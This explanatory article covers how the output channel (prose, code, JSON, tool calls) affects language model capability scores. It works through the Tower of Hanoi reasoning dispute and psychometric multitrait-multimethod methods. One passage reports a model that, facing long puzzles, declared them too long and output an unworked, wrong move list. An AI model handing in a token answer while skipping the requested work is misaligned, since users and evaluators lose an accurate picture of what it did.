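# Separating capability from output modality in language model evaluations

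## What does it mean for a capability score to depend on the output channel?

Researchers measure what a language model can do by giving it tasks and scoring its answers, and every test requires the answers to take a particular form. That form, called the output channel or output modality, may be ordinary prose, a rigid notation such as JSON (labelled fields that other software can read), a computer program, or a tool call (a command that triggers an action in other software). A model that does well in one channel may do badly in another on what looks like the same problem, and then it is unclear which score, if either, describes the model's ability.

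### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A public argument in June 2025 centred on this point. It began with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tried to find where reasoning models break down. (A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers.) The paper used puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of N disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the solver must first shift all the others to the spare peg, then shift them again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight,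 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The models had to give the complete list of moves, each written as three numbers: the disk, the peg it left and the peg it reached. A simulator ran the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Past that point the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had tokens to spare. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving skills that generalise.

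The paper got a lot of attention. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, recorded that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked whether it was a "knockout blow". Willison was less impressed. He compared the puzzles to earlier trick questions, except that a tester can enlarge these puzzles until the model runs out of tokens.

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), changed the output channel. Lawsen asked models for a Lua function that prints the solution to the fifteen-disk puzzle when run, and reported "very high accuracy" from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out every move would have taken about 328,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, five times the Apple team's limit.

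This comment is weak evidence. It doesn't give percentages or the number of trials, which Lawsen attributed to a small budget. The language model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen later called it "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and the news site The Decoder described it as a joke filled with errors that many people took seriously.

The most important error concerned the token limit. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model must rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The text would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and the largest puzzle that fits would have about seven disks, close to the size at which the models' performance collapsed. Readers objected that models do not do this. The corrected version counts the list once, which raises the maximum to twelve or thirteen disks for 64,000 tokens and thirteen for 100,000, but the models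 were failing at eight. Lawsen conceded the gap and instead argued that models cut long answers short before they reach any limit.

One of Lawsen's criticisms was correct. River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, has no solution when there are six or more pairs of travellers and the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They kept their conclusion, and for Hanoi they had good reason to. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, long before the model could run out of space.

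There is some evidence that models do cut answers short. When *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reran the Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Some of the "collapse" was therefore a model not attempting the task in the form the test required, but probably not all of it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, although no single answer was long.

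### One puzzle, perhaps two abilities

Why did none of this settle the matter? Because the two formats may not test the same thing.

The standard function for solving the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and is the same for three disks as for fifteen. It is also a textbook exercise, so a model may be recalling it. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for barring code, and compared themselves to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand even though software would give the answer at once. When someone runs the function, the computer works through the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks. This external execution removes the part of the task at which the models had failed.

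The list has the opposite problem. It requires hundreds of correct steps in a row, and small slips add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect list is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves: 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and 0.6 per cent for nine. The model is the same throughout, but the list is about sixteen times longer for nine disks than for five, so a graph of success against the number of disks looks like a collapse.

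In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on eight long, repetitive tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. They found that assuming independent errors fit the data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, accumulate over the text until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and a count of the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. It matched the observed accuracy closely in most cases but failed outright in one. They offer this account as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

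Some of the Apple results are hard to explain by a steady build-up of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. Chan's rerun suggests that the model had stopped working out the moves at the larger size, but nobody in the dispute tested this directly.

So the two findings are compatible. A model can have a method for solving the puzzle and still be unable to carry it out by hand for several hundred steps. Chan argues that supplying the algorithm did not help because the models already had it and failed at executing it. Shojaee and colleagues take the same result as a sign that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. They disagree mainly about whether "reasoning" means finding the method or executing it, and more trials with either format would not resolve that.

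*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested a third channel, in which models made each move through a separate tool call. The software tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time. Even with this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at fewer disks than when they wrote a list of moves, and they often looped back to positions they had already visited. These were single runs on two models, so the exact number of disks at which they failed means little, but the result is evidence against treating the tool channel as the written list without the bookkeeping. A model that acts one move at a time has to find its place in the solution again at every turn, and that may be a separate difficulty.

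Later work has tried to test the parts of the task separately. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the optimal strategy and has the model answer in a structured format, so that a wrong choice of move can be distinguished from a mistake about where the disks are. Newer models still show the pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly past some size of puzzle, often by more than 50 per cent. But whether language models can execute a long procedure depends a good deal on the system built around them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into tiny steps and completes more than a million of them without a mistake, which is about the length of a Hanoi solution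 with twenty disks.

The dispute lacked a design that varies ability and format separately. Psychologists have had one since 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure each of several abilities with each of several methods.

### The terms

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. A score is only evidence of a capability. It can be too low because something about the test kept the model from showing the capability, or too high because the model found an easier way to get the answer.

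Trait is the psychologists' word for the ability that a test aims to measure. Planning is a trait, and so is carrying out a long procedure without error. The method is the way the tester measures the trait. In principle this covers everything from the wording of the question to the scoring rule, but the part that matters here is the output channel. (In AI research "modality" often distinguishes text from images or sound. An output modality in the present sense is narrower, and prose and JSON count as two of them although both are text.)

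The harness is the software that prompts a model, gives it tools, and collects and scores its answers. It can affect a score without anyone noticing. The Apple team's harness searched each response for a list of moves, and the team then analyzed only the responses in the requested format. Their accuracy figures therefore exclude one effect of the output channel, the model's failure to follow the format, but still include another, the length of the answer.

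Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, for instance with better prompts, more attempts or extra tools. Which methods are fair depends on the trait being measured. Letting the model write a program is fair if evaluators want to know whether it can get the Tower of Hanoi solved, but not if they want to know whether it can carry out the steps itself, because the program carries them out instead.

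Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how much evidence a score gives for a claim about that ability. By this definition, a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The Hanoi list is decent evidence about long error-free execution, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, which is what the Apple paper's boldest conclusions were about.

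### Level shifts and rank-order changes

Suppose evaluators ask three models the same questions twice, once for answers in free text and once for answers in JSON. The invented scores below show two ways JSON might lower the results.

| Model | Free text | JSON, with a level shift | JSON, with a rank-order change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 60 |

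The average falls by ten points in both cases, so averages alone can't distinguish them. In a level shift, the change of channel moves every model's score by about the same amount. Model A still leads, and an evaluator who knows the size of the shift can add ten points to recover the free-text scores. In a rank-order change, the new channel lowers some models' scores more than others', because the JSON test partly measures how well each model handles JSON. Model A drops from first place to last, and no single correction can recover the free-text scores.

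Level shifts are harmless if the only aim is to rank models that all took the test in the same channel, but they matter when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 65. In free text, both A and B score above 65. After the level shift, only A does, although neither model has become less able. Comparisons across channels can also mislead. A's JSON score and B's free-text score are both 70, so the two models appear equally capable when they are not.

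The Hanoi results resemble a very large level shift, with scores near zero for long lists and high scores for functions. They cannot show whether the order of the models also changed, because differences between models are hidden when one channel scores every model at the bottom of the scale and another scores every model at the top. In any case, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both the Apple experiments and Lawsen's.

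### How often test makers check

Bean and colleagues did the largest survey of these questions among the works discussed here. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest. This process yielded 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) or substantially changed an existing one.

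Of the papers reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Comparisons with other benchmarks aimed at a similar ability appeared in 35.2 per cent of the papers. Such a comparison is the least one would want before claiming that two tests measure the same thing. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real change of rank from noise.

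Of the benchmarks in the survey, 46.4 per cent included free responses, 40.0 per cent included multiple choice, and 21.1 per cent included structured formats such as JSON. For 8.6 per cent of the benchmarks, a structured format was the only way to answer. On those benchmarks, a model that can work out the answer but gets the notation wrong can get the same score as a model that cannot work it out.

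Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their survey has limits. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of them influential. Most papers had a single main reviewer. In a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decimal places in the survey's percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the broad picture does not depend on them.

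Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether the model can use the required format, and allowing retries, so that a formatting slip is not counted as a failure at the task. They also discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators wanted to test reasoning, and gave their model a calculator because arithmetic slips would distort the scores. Bean and colleagues suggest building the remedy into the benchmark by letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring software then evaluates. Lawsen took the same step with the Lua function, where the model states the procedure and a computer carries it out. This step is easier to defend for GSM8K, because its creators had already identified arithmetic as a possible distortion, whereas Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test the execution.

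## How does a multitrait-multimethod matrix tell a trait from a method?

Suppose several dozen models take a planning test and a mathematics test, both with answers in JSON, and the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Planning and mathematics may draw on a common ability. Or the models that write clean JSON may be picking up points on both tests. Nobody can tell which from these scores, and a third test in JSON wouldn't help. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out what would. Researchers should measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every set of scores with every other. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other.)

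The design treats every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that people's scores differ partly because of the trait and partly because of how the tester measured it. Psychologists had suspected this for decades. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63. He judged this too high by common sense alone, and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every judgement.

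Measuring the same trait with a second method can reveal when a correlation comes from the method. In one data set that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, researchers interviewed 57 people about their fathers and their bosses, and also had them fill in a checklist. In the interview, the two attitudes correlated at 0.64. But attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with attitude to the boss on the checklist. The 0.64 therefore probably owed a lot to the interview, which makes it weak evidence for a general attitude to authority.

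Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, trace discriminant validity to the criteria that psychologists first read from these matrices. A test can lack either kind of validity. An early test of "social intelligence" had three subtests that correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31 but with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the social subtests did not measure a separate ability.

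### An invented matrix for three channels

The numbers in this example are invented. A very large group of models takes nine tests, which measure mathematical reasoning (M), planning (P) and reading comprehension (R) once each with answers in free text, in code and through tool calls. The table shows the correlations between tests across models. The upper half is blank because it would repeat the lower half.

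| | M text | P text | R text | M code | P code | R code | M tool | P tool | R tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M text | (0.58) | | | | | | | | |
| P text | 0.335 | (0.58) | | | | | | | |
| R text | 0.335 | 0.335 | (0.58) | | | | | | |
| M code | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.245 | (0.74) | | | | | |
| P code | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.495 | (0.74) | | | | |
| R code | 0.245 | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.495 | 0.495 | (0.74) | | | |
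| M tool | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.245 | (0.85) | | |
| P tool | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.605 | (0.85) | |
| R tool | 0.245 | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.245 | **0.49** | 0.605 | 0.605 | (0.85) |

There are four kinds of cell, and their formal names are clumsy but exact:

- The nine values in brackets are reliabilities (monotrait-monomethod). Each is the share of the differences between models' scores that would recur if the same models took an equivalent test in the same channel.
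- The nine values in bold are validities (monotrait-heteromethod), which compare the same trait in two different channels.
- The nine values of 0.335, 0.495 and 0.605 compare different traits in the same channel (heterotrait-monomethod).
- The eighteen values of 0.245 compare different traits in different channels (heterotrait-heteromethod).

The last group is the baseline, because two tests that share neither trait nor channel should correlate least. They may still correlate, as they do here, because the abilities themselves are correlated.

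### Applying the criteria

Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria. The first, which tests convergent validity, is that the validities must be reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They gave no figure for "large enough", but 0.49 would satisfy most people, and all three channels pass. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity.

Each validity must also be higher than the baseline values in its row and column. Planning in text should correlate better with planning in code than with mathematics in code, and planning in code should correlate better with planning in text than with mathematics in text. The example meets this requirement throughout, since 0.49 is higher than 0.245. Real tests often fail it. When officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership on eleven variables, only one variable passed.

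For output channels, the most important requirement is that a test correlate more highly with a test of the same trait in another channel than with tests of other traits in its own channel. The same-trait correlation is 0.49 for all three channels. Free text passes because its correlation between different traits is only 0.335. Code narrowly fails at 0.495, and tool calls clearly fail at 0.605. A model's mathematics score through tool calls therefore predicts its planning score through tool calls better than its planning score in text does.

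Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same wherever they are measured. If mathematics and planning are the closest pair in text, they should also be the closest pair in code and across channels, even if every correlation in one channel is higher. The invented matrix meets this criterion trivially, because all three pairs of traits are equally close. In real data, if mathematics and planning were the closest pair in text and the most distant in code, one of the code tests would probably be measuring something other than its intended trait.

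*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth guideline as a corollary of the pattern rule. Under this guideline, the average correlation between different traits should be about the same within each method. Here it ranges from 0.335 in text to 0.605 in tool calls, a sign that the channels affect scores to different degrees.

### Why the most reliable channel does worst

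Tool calls have the highest reliability in the example, 0.85 compared with 0.58 for text, but they distinguish the three abilities least well. An evaluator who ran each test twice and kept the channel with the most consistent scores would therefore choose tool calls.

Reliability includes everything about a score that recurs, whether or not the test is meant to measure it. A model that habitually puts the wrong arguments into its tool calls will lose points every time it takes the mathematics test, and on the planning and reading tests too. The habit therefore raises both the reliability of each tool-call test and the correlations between them. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Only comparing different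 methods can exclude effects specific to one of them.

Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, adds a rule that the reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix. The example breaks this rule because two different abilities measured through tool calls correlate at 0.605, while a text test has a reliability of only 0.58, which is how strongly it would correlate with an equivalent text test.

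A real personality inventory had a similar problem. Five of its scales had reliabilities of about 0.9, but two of them correlated with each other at 0.90, so those two were nearly interchangeable. When people rated themselves on the same two traits, the correlation was 0.47. These self-ratings were much shorter than the inventory and almost certainly less reliable, yet they agreed slightly better with ratings by peers (an average of 0.39, against 0.33 for the inventory). Campbell and Fiske attributed part of the problem to scoring, because the inventory counted the same answer towards several scales. A benchmark suite could have the same problem if it calculated its "planning" and "tool use" scores from the same runs.

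### Correcting for unreliability

The low reliability of text is another difficulty, because random error pulls correlations towards zero. Two tests of the same ability can correlate weakly merely because one of them is noisy. Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904, assuming that an observed score is a true score plus random error. That assumption became the basis of classical test theory (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

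The reasoning is short. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (the amount by which they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (their spreads). If the errors are random and unrelated to anything else, they add nothing to the covariance on average, but they do widen the spreads. The divisor is then too large and the correlation too small. Reliability is the share of variance that is not error, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so multiplying each observed spread by the square root of its reliability gives the spread of the true scores. This yields the correction for attenuation:

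corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

For the same trait in text and code, the corrected correlation is 0.49 ÷ √(0.58 × 0.74), or about 0.75. The correction also changes the other comparisons.

| Pair of tests | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, text and code | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Same trait, text and tool calls | 0.49 | 0.70 |
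| Same trait, code and tool calls | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Different traits, both in text | 0.335 | 0.58 |
| Different traits, both in code | 0.495 | 0.67 |
| Different traits, both in tool calls | 0.605 | 0.71 |

Correcting for noise shows differences between the three validities, which had looked identical. Text and code agree best, and code and tool calls agree worst. Code's agreement with text (0.75) now exceeds the correlation between different traits in code (0.67), but its agreement with tool calls (0.62) is still lower. Code's earlier narrow failure against text therefore came from noise in the text tests. Campbell and Fiske had warned that an unreliable test can make the method effect in its partner look larger than it is. Tool calls still fail this comparison with both text and code, though only narrowly with text.

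None of the corrected validities comes close to 1, the value one would expect if two channels measured exactly the same thing. The correction removes noise but not the effect of method, because the "true score" in this theory is the part of a score that recurs, which includes the steady effect of the channel.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on several cautions about the correction for attenuation from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. Corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are unsuitable for significance tests, and the correction does not improve the original measurements. Corrected values can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. If both reliabilities were 0.40, for example, an observed correlation of 0.49 would become 1.2. Schumacker takes such values as a sign that the errors were not random, and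 advises reporting them as 1. Underestimated reliabilities could also produce them.

### A matrix from 1959

Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from published studies, and most of them gave poor evidence of validity. One of the simplest covers knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, with some questions in words and others in pictures.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
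|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | **0.61** | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | **0.51** | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The validities are 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. Taken alone, they would pass as respectable evidence that both tests work. Both also beat the baseline values of 0.45 and 0.49, although electrical facts do so by only 0.02. But both fall below the correlations between different subjects in the same form, 0.63 for words and 0.64 for pictures. (With only two traits there is no pattern of relations to check.)

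Unreliability doesn't explain the failure. Correcting for it raises the validities to 0.71 and 0.74, but it also raises the same-form correlations to 0.79 and 0.86. Correction helps electrical facts against the baseline, since its validity becomes 0.74 and the closest baseline correlation becomes 0.63. The tests seem to distinguish the two subjects a little, but the form of the question matters more. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that question form accounted for about twice as much of the systematic variance as subject matter did, and that a general factor common to all four tests accounted for most of the rest.

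The general factor could have reflected real competence, perhaps gained from working in industry, or the way people handled the answer sheets. All four tests were multiple choice, and people marked their answers on the same machine-read sheets, so any skill or carelessness with the sheets would have appeared in every cell of the matrix. In language model terms, the tests used two forms of question but only one output channel. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the general factor without adding traits and methods that differed more.

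In the published matrices, method usually mattered more than trait. Campbell and Fiske said they had not sought out bad examples, and that unpublished studies they knew of showed the same pattern. Their best case was a set of ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, but only 13 of those traits clearly beat the baseline in all three comparisons between self-ratings, teammates' ratings and staff ratings. Nearly four decades later, Fiske (1997) still wondered in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)* whether published matrices were improving.

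### What a matrix can miss

A matrix of correlations contains no information about average scores. In the earlier three-model example, free-text and JSON scores correlate at exactly 1 under the level shift, so the matrix would not show the shift. Under the rank-order change, they correlate at about −0.14. Marsh and colleagues note that later writers added agreement between average scores as a separate criterion.

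The models must also differ in ability. If a study includes only models of similar strength, its correlations shrink, and comparisons between those correlations can be distorted if the range of ability narrows more for some traits than for others. At the extreme, as with the longest Tower of Hanoi lists, scores don't vary at all, so correlations can't be computed.

Methods that resemble each other cause the opposite problem, because they inflate agreement. JSON answers and tool calls would therefore be a poor pair, since models often have to write tool calls in JSON. The same concern arises when the methods are language models. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026), three models rated 1,626 occupations on six types of vocational interest. Different models' ratings of the same type correlated at 0.949 on average and at least 0.850, while their ratings of different types correlated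 at 0.670 at most. This is an excellent result on Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but the three models shared a prompt and some training data, so the paper treats it as agreement between models rather than as accuracy.

When two channels do not agree at all, Campbell and Fiske offer three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the "trait" is really more than one thing. A matrix alone cannot show which of these is right, so it could not have settled the Tower of Hanoi dispute. Fiske also warns that a trait researchers can measure by only one method may be inseparable from that method. The ability to carry out hundreds of Hanoi moves without a program is close to being such a trait.

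Success at telling traits apart is also always provisional. A planning test that is distinct from mathematics and reading tests may still turn out to measure instruction following if the matrix didn't include a measure of it.

The criteria are rules of thumb, and researchers can count how often a set of measures meets them. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) did this for language models simulating users with given personalities. Of 360 checks, 99 per cent met the convergent criterion, 79 per cent beat the baseline correlations and 71 per cent beat the correlations within a method. But such a count treats a miss by 0.005 the same as a miss by 0.3, and it doesn't account for chance. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.72, so code's narrow failure in the invented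 example could be due to chance.

Formal tests need far more data. Marsh and colleagues applied theirs to 18,047 school students, and no evaluator has that many language models that differ in interesting ways. Their study treated school subjects as the methods. Correlations between the same trait in different subjects were only 0.04 higher than correlations between different traits in the same subject. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, was about 0.005, so the difference was small but real.

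Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, record another early objection, that the criteria depend on unstated assumptions, such as that a method affects every trait equally. Tool calls could easily violate that assumption, for instance by disrupting a long planning task much more than a short reading question. Campbell and Fiske knew that other researchers were proposing statistical summaries of the matrix, but thought these were premature. They wanted psychologists to use the matrix to find out which tests to repair or throw away. Schmitt and Stults found that at least half of the studies they reviewed only printed the correlations and discussed them against the criteria.

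## How are trait variance and method variance calculated?

Campbell and Fiske's criteria show whether a test passes, but not how much of the difference between scores comes from the trait and how much from the channel. Psychologists usually estimate those shares with a factor model. A factor is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that would explain why certain tests correlate. There is one factor for each trait and one for each method, and every score is a sum:

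score = (trait loading × trait factor) + (method loading × method factor) + error

A loading is a number for how strongly a test depends on a factor. Put all scores and factors on a scale where their variance is 1, and assume that trait factors, method factors and errors are unrelated to one another. (The traits may still correlate among themselves.) The square of a loading is then the share of variance that comes from that factor, and the remainder is error. These are the values for the invented matrix of three traits and three channels:

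| Channel | Trait loading | Method loading | Trait share | Method share | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.7 | 0.3 | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Code | 0.7 | 0.5 | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Tool calls | 0.7 | 0.6 | 49% | 36% | 15% |

The trait contributes the same amount in every channel. Only the method share makes tool calls the most reliable channel.

### From correlations to shares

The hypothetical matrix is simple enough to solve by hand if the channel effects are uncorrelated, meaning that a language model's skill with code is unrelated to its skill with tool calls.

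- Two tests of the same trait in different channels have only the trait in common, so their correlation is the product of their trait loadings. It is 0.49 for every pair of channels, which makes each loading 0.7.
- For different traits in different channels, the correlation is 0.49 times the correlation between the traits. It is 0.245, so the traits correlate at 0.5.
- Different traits in the same channel also have the channel in common. In text this raises the correlation from 0.245 to 0.335, and the extra 0.09 is the square of the method loading. The same subtraction gives 0.25 for code and 0.36 for tool calls.

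Real matrices are never this consistent, so researchers use software that searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

The split between trait and method variance depends heavily on the assumption that the channels are unrelated. If the three traits are instead completely unrelated and the channel effects correlate at between 0.45 and 0.60, a trait share of 24.5 per cent for every test and method shares of 33.5, 49.5 and 60.5 per cent reproduce every correlation in the matrix exactly. This moves half of the trait variance to the methods. The nine tests cannot show which account is right, because the variance they all share could come from related abilities or from related channels.

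### Four versions of the factor model

The fullest version lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual "gold standard" because it treats traits and methods alike, but they do not consider it the empirical gold standard. The software often fails to reach a solution or gives an impossible one, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

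The invented matrix helps to explain why. Eid (2000) notes in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* that this version has no unique solution when all the tests that depend on a factor have equal loadings on it, as they do in this matrix. Real loadings differ a little, which may make the solution unique in principle, but it then depends on small differences that chance can easily distort.

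A solution that looks acceptable may still have the wrong labels. Marsh (1989), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, reanalyzed answers from 189 people about their feelings, behaviour and beliefs towards the church, each measured with four kinds of scale. The data also included how many days a year each person attended services. Attendance should have followed the traits, above all behaviour. In the correlated-methods version it correlated more strongly with every "method" factor than with any trait factor, so the method factors had apparently absorbed the attitude itself. (That solution was also one of the poorly determined ones.)

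Marsh recommended a version called correlated uniqueness, which David Kenny had proposed in the 1970s for studies with only two traits. It splits each score into a trait part and a leftover, and it allows leftovers from the same method to correlate instead of adding method factors. Under this version, attendance in the church data correlated well with the traits, and most strongly with behaviour, as the original researcher had predicted.

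Correlated uniqueness also nearly always produces a proper solution. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (a later paper with the same main title), fitted both versions to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and to 180 simulated ones. Correlated uniqueness gave proper solutions for 99 per cent of the real matrices and 96 per cent of the simulated ones, compared with 24 and 22 per cent for the correlated-methods version. The correlated-methods version did better with more people and more tests, and worst on small matrices from small samples, which is what a study of a few dozen language models in three channels would produce.

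A solution that converges can still be wrong. Correlated uniqueness assumes that methods are unrelated. If the second account of the invented matrix were true, correlated uniqueness would still give a trait share of 49 per cent, twice the real figure, and a correlation of 0.5 between unrelated traits. Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004), in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, found substantial bias of this kind in simulations where method loadings and the correlations between methods were both large. Such bias is a realistic worry for JSON and tool calls. The leftover variance also combines method effects with random error, so reliability can look too low. For reasons like these, Lance, Noble and Scullen (2002), in *A critique of the correlated trait-correlated method and correlated uniqueness models*, preferred the correlated-methods version and kept correlated uniqueness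 as a fallback.

Eid's solution is to choose one method as the reference and give method factors only to the others. The trait is then whatever the reference method measures reliably, and a method effect is the part of another method's reliable scores that the reference cannot predict. With free text as the reference, 41 per cent of the variance in the invented code scores is predictable from text, 33 per cent is specific to code and 26 per cent is error. For tool calls the figures are 41, 44 and 15 per cent. These shares have a clear meaning, but the trait now includes text's own method variance, so "planning" means planning as a model expresses it in prose.

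The choice of reference can also affect how well the model fits. In ratings of 80 managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates, Eid found that self-ratings made the best reference, although the data did not rule out the other two. For language models, free text would be a natural reference for measuring how much a stricter format lowers scores, but a poor one if the concern is that free text itself distorts them.

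The fourth version, the direct product model, drops the assumption that trait and method effects add. In work with E. J. O'Connell that began in 1967, Campbell concluded that the effects multiply. In this model, once error is removed, the correlation between two tests is the correlation between their traits times the correlation between their methods. For example, one pair of traits might correlate at 0.2 across two channels and another pair at 0.6. If effects add, using a single channel might raise both correlations by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7. If effects multiply and the channels correlate at 0.8, the correlations rise to 0.25 and 0.75, so the stronger one increases more.

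The direct product model also implies that, after correction for error, the correlation between any two traits is the same in every channel. The invented matrix does not fit this, because the correlation is 0.58 in text, 0.67 in code and 0.71 in tool calls. Another drawback is that a product of correlations does not divide a score into additive trait and method shares.

Multiplication is still plausible for output channels. Suppose a model must solve a problem and format the answer, and it formats 80 per cent of answers correctly whether or not it has solved the problem. If it solves 90 per cent of the problems, it scores 72 per cent and loses 18 points to formatting, but if it solves 30 per cent, it scores 24 per cent and loses only 6. This example multiplies scores, whereas the direct product model multiplies correlations, but it is a reason not to assume that the effects add.

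Marsh and colleagues report that even experts do not agree on which version is best. An evaluator who publishes a method share should therefore state which version they used to calculate it, and preferably also report the result from another version.

### Typical shares in tests of people

The best-known averages come from *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (Cote and Buckley, 1987), which examined 70 published data sets. On average, traits accounted for about 42 per cent of the variance, methods for 26 per cent and error for 32 per cent.

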